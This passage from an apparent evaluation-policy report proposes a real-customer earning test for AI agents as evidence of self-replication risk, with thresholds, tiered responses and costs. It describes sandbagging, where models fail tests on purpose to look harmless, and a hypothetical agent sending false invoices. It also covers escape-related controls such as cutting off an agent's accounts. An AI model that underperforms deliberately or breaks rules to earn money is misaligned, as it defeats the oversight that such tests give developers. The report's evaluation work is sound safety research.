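| 5% and 10% | 435 |

Make Me a Million-Bench had five businesses for each model. With groups that small, a standard test would detect a difference between success rates of 10% and 30% only about 2% of the time. Even if one model had no successes, the other would need at least four out of five for the test to detect a difference.

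Comparing average profits instead of success rates would still require many businesses. In Andon Labs' figures, Claude Fable 5.2 lost between $95 and $503 per business, with a standard deviation of about $171. With that much variation, a test would need about 46 businesses in each group to detect a $100 difference in average profit. Results would probably vary much more over six months, because one business might find a large customer while most found none.

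Overlap between businesses would also raise the number needed. Suppose the 62 businesses fall into groups of four in the same field, with a correlation of 0.1 between the results in each group. The testers would then need 62 × (1 + 3 × 0.1), or about 81 businesses. The correlation of 0.23 in Make Me a Million-Bench would be the wrong figure here, because it includes differences between models, which are part of what a test of one model is meant to measure.

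A smaller test is enough for testers to decide whether an expensive one is worthwhile. They could start 25 businesses and agree beforehand to investigate further if at least four succeed. The table shows how often four or more would succeed, assuming the results are independent.

| True success rate | Chance that at least 4 of 25 succeed |
|---|---|
| 5%, the assumed rate for luck | 3% |
| 10% | 24% |
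| 20% | 77% |
| 30% | 97% |

Requiring six successes would nearly eliminate false alarms from luck, but it would miss about one in five models that succeed 30% of the time. Requiring four is better if a false alarm leads only to more testing. A stricter rule would be justified if crossing the threshold halted a company's work.

### Levels and responses

The next table gives this report's own proposal for what should follow from each result. The cost of a copy is the money a new agent needs until its income covers its costs. Testers can estimate it from the successful businesses. If those businesses fell an average of $1,800 below their starting balance before they began to recover, a copy costs $1,800.

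| Level | Result of the 25-business test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Trading profit | At least 4 take in more than they spend on goods, advertising and fees | Publish the accounts and repeat the test with the next major model |
| Self-funding | At least 4 also cover computing and human help | Run the full set of replication tests on the same model, and start the human comparison |
| Pays for a copy | At least 4 have a surplus as large as the cost of a copy | Have outside evaluators test whether the agent can start a copy and keep it running in a closed network, and rehearse cutting off its accounts |
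| Could grow | The average surplus of all 25, counting a loss as zero, is at least the cost of a copy | Limit long-running use of the model until replication tests or tested safeguards show that the remaining steps are out of its reach |

At the highest level, the replication ratio would be about 1 or more if each copy did as well as the original. One lucky sale could raise the average enough to produce that ratio, so the testers should check whether the result holds without the most successful business. If it doesn't, they should repeat the test before limiting the model's use.

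The responses start with more testing because profit is only moderate evidence that a model can replicate. In the earlier made-up example, the chance that a model could replicate rose from 5% to 14% once it had passed an earning test. That increase would justify a few weeks of further tests, but a company would be unlikely to give up a product because of it. The case for limiting a model would be much stronger if it reached the self-funding level and also passed direct replication tests.

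Poor conduct should make the response stricter. For example, a model that reached the self-funding level by sending false invoices should face the tests listed for a model that can pay for a copy. It has shown that it will break rules, and rules such as identity checks might otherwise stop an uncontrolled agent.

No agent has met even the lowest level in a public test with real customers. All 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench lost money even before computing costs, and Anthropic's office vending machines were a single operation that had a great deal of help. Agents running simulated vending machines would pass every level if simulations counted, which is a good reason to require real customers.

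A fixed rule could also become outdated. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. It had also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Developers could keep the benefits of a fixed rule by responding automatically when a model passes, while treating a failure as only one piece of evidence. An agent that can't sell anything might still replicate using free or stolen computing power, so a model that fails an earning test should still be tested for replication.

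### The cost in money and time

The price of the test would depend mostly on the computing bill. The table assumes $1,000 in starting money for each business, 26 weeks of trading, and people who work ten hours a week for $25 an hour.

| | 25 agents | 62 agents | 62 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $25,000 | $62,000 | $62,000 |
| Computing at $2.22 a day | $10,000 | $25,000 | – |
| Computing at $133 a day | $605,000 | $1.5 million | – |
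| Pay | – | – | $403,000 |

The smaller test would therefore cost between about $35,000 and $630,000, and the full comparison between about $550,000 and $2 million. These figures leave out the testers' salaries and assume the businesses lose or spend all their starting money. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but a small evaluation group might struggle. If testers started with 25 agents, they would pay for the human group only if the model showed some promise.

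The length of the test is a harder problem. GPT-6 Sol came out three weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a six-month test of Astra would have ended long after customers could use its successor. Six months is also more than six times the minimum of 20 working days that the European code suggests is enough for most evaluations.

OpenAI runs automated evaluations before every major release and uses slower "deep dives" to check what the results mean. A simulation such as Vending-Bench 2 could similarly serve as a quick test alongside the six-month one. If a new model did much better in the simulation than the last model to complete the six-month test, its developer could apply the next level's response until it had real results. This rule would be cautious, because simulated profits have been a poor guide to real ones.

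The six-month test would then run on a schedule instead of delaying each release. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than studies of one model at its release. But testing too often can leave too little time to improve the methods, which is why Anthropic lengthened the interval between its main assessments from three months to six in 2024.

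### Harm to real customers

A test with real customers can hurt people who never agreed to take part. An agent might sell a builder an incorrect energy report, or send thousands of unwanted emails. Testers should bar agents from giving medical, legal and financial advice, keep a fund for refunds, and have somebody on call who can stop a business immediately. Each time that person steps in, testers should log it as human help.

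These protections also make the test less realistic, because they would not bind an agent outside anyone's control. The European code asks developers to get the best performance they can from a model, using the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. That is sensible in a closed laboratory, but it would be reckless to let such a model deal with real customers.

The best compromise is probably to run the ordinary model with real customers and a version with fewer safeguards in a simulation. If removing those safeguards doubled the simulated profit, the real profit would be a serious underestimate of what the model could earn without them. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is especially appropriate when the tested agent had to obey rules that an uncontrolled one could ignore.

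### Models that fail on purpose

A model might do badly on a test on purpose to appear harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got more multiplication problems wrong after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. An earning test with published thresholds gives a model a similar reason to fail, because it might have read that a profit would bring restrictions.

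OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging as a research category and proposes either finding a way to bring out the model's real ability or assuming a cautious upper limit on it. The company's framework for European and Californian law uses a model that subtly underperforms when told to as an example of the lowest of three loss-of-control tiers. OpenAI therefore expects even fairly limited models to be capable of this kind of underperformance.

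Testing more businesses can't rule out that a model is failing on purpose. If 25 businesses all failed independently, the model's true success rate would probably be below about 11%. But if the model failed on purpose, all 25 failures would have the same cause, and a thousand more would not show whether it could have succeeded.

Deliberate business failure is also easy to disguise. GPT-6.2 Astra's inactivity in Make Me a Million-Bench and Fable 5.2's caution in Vending-Bench 2 are not good evidence of sandbagging, since both models gave ordinary reasons for their behavior. But a model that was failing on purpose could give the same reasons.

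Testers can check by reading the model's reasoning, which METR thinks is likely to reveal harmful plans because the most advanced models still depend on written reasoning for hard tasks. They can also train a copy of the model briefly on successful business records. A sudden jump in profit would suggest that the model already had the skill, although the copy might have learned something new.

Comparing test results with ordinary use may be the most practical check. Thousands of people could soon be running businesses with the same models through services such as Andon Labs' Pion, and a model would find it hard to tell a declared test from any other customer's shop. If, with similar money and help, it earned clearly more for those customers than for the testers, the developer should use the higher figure.
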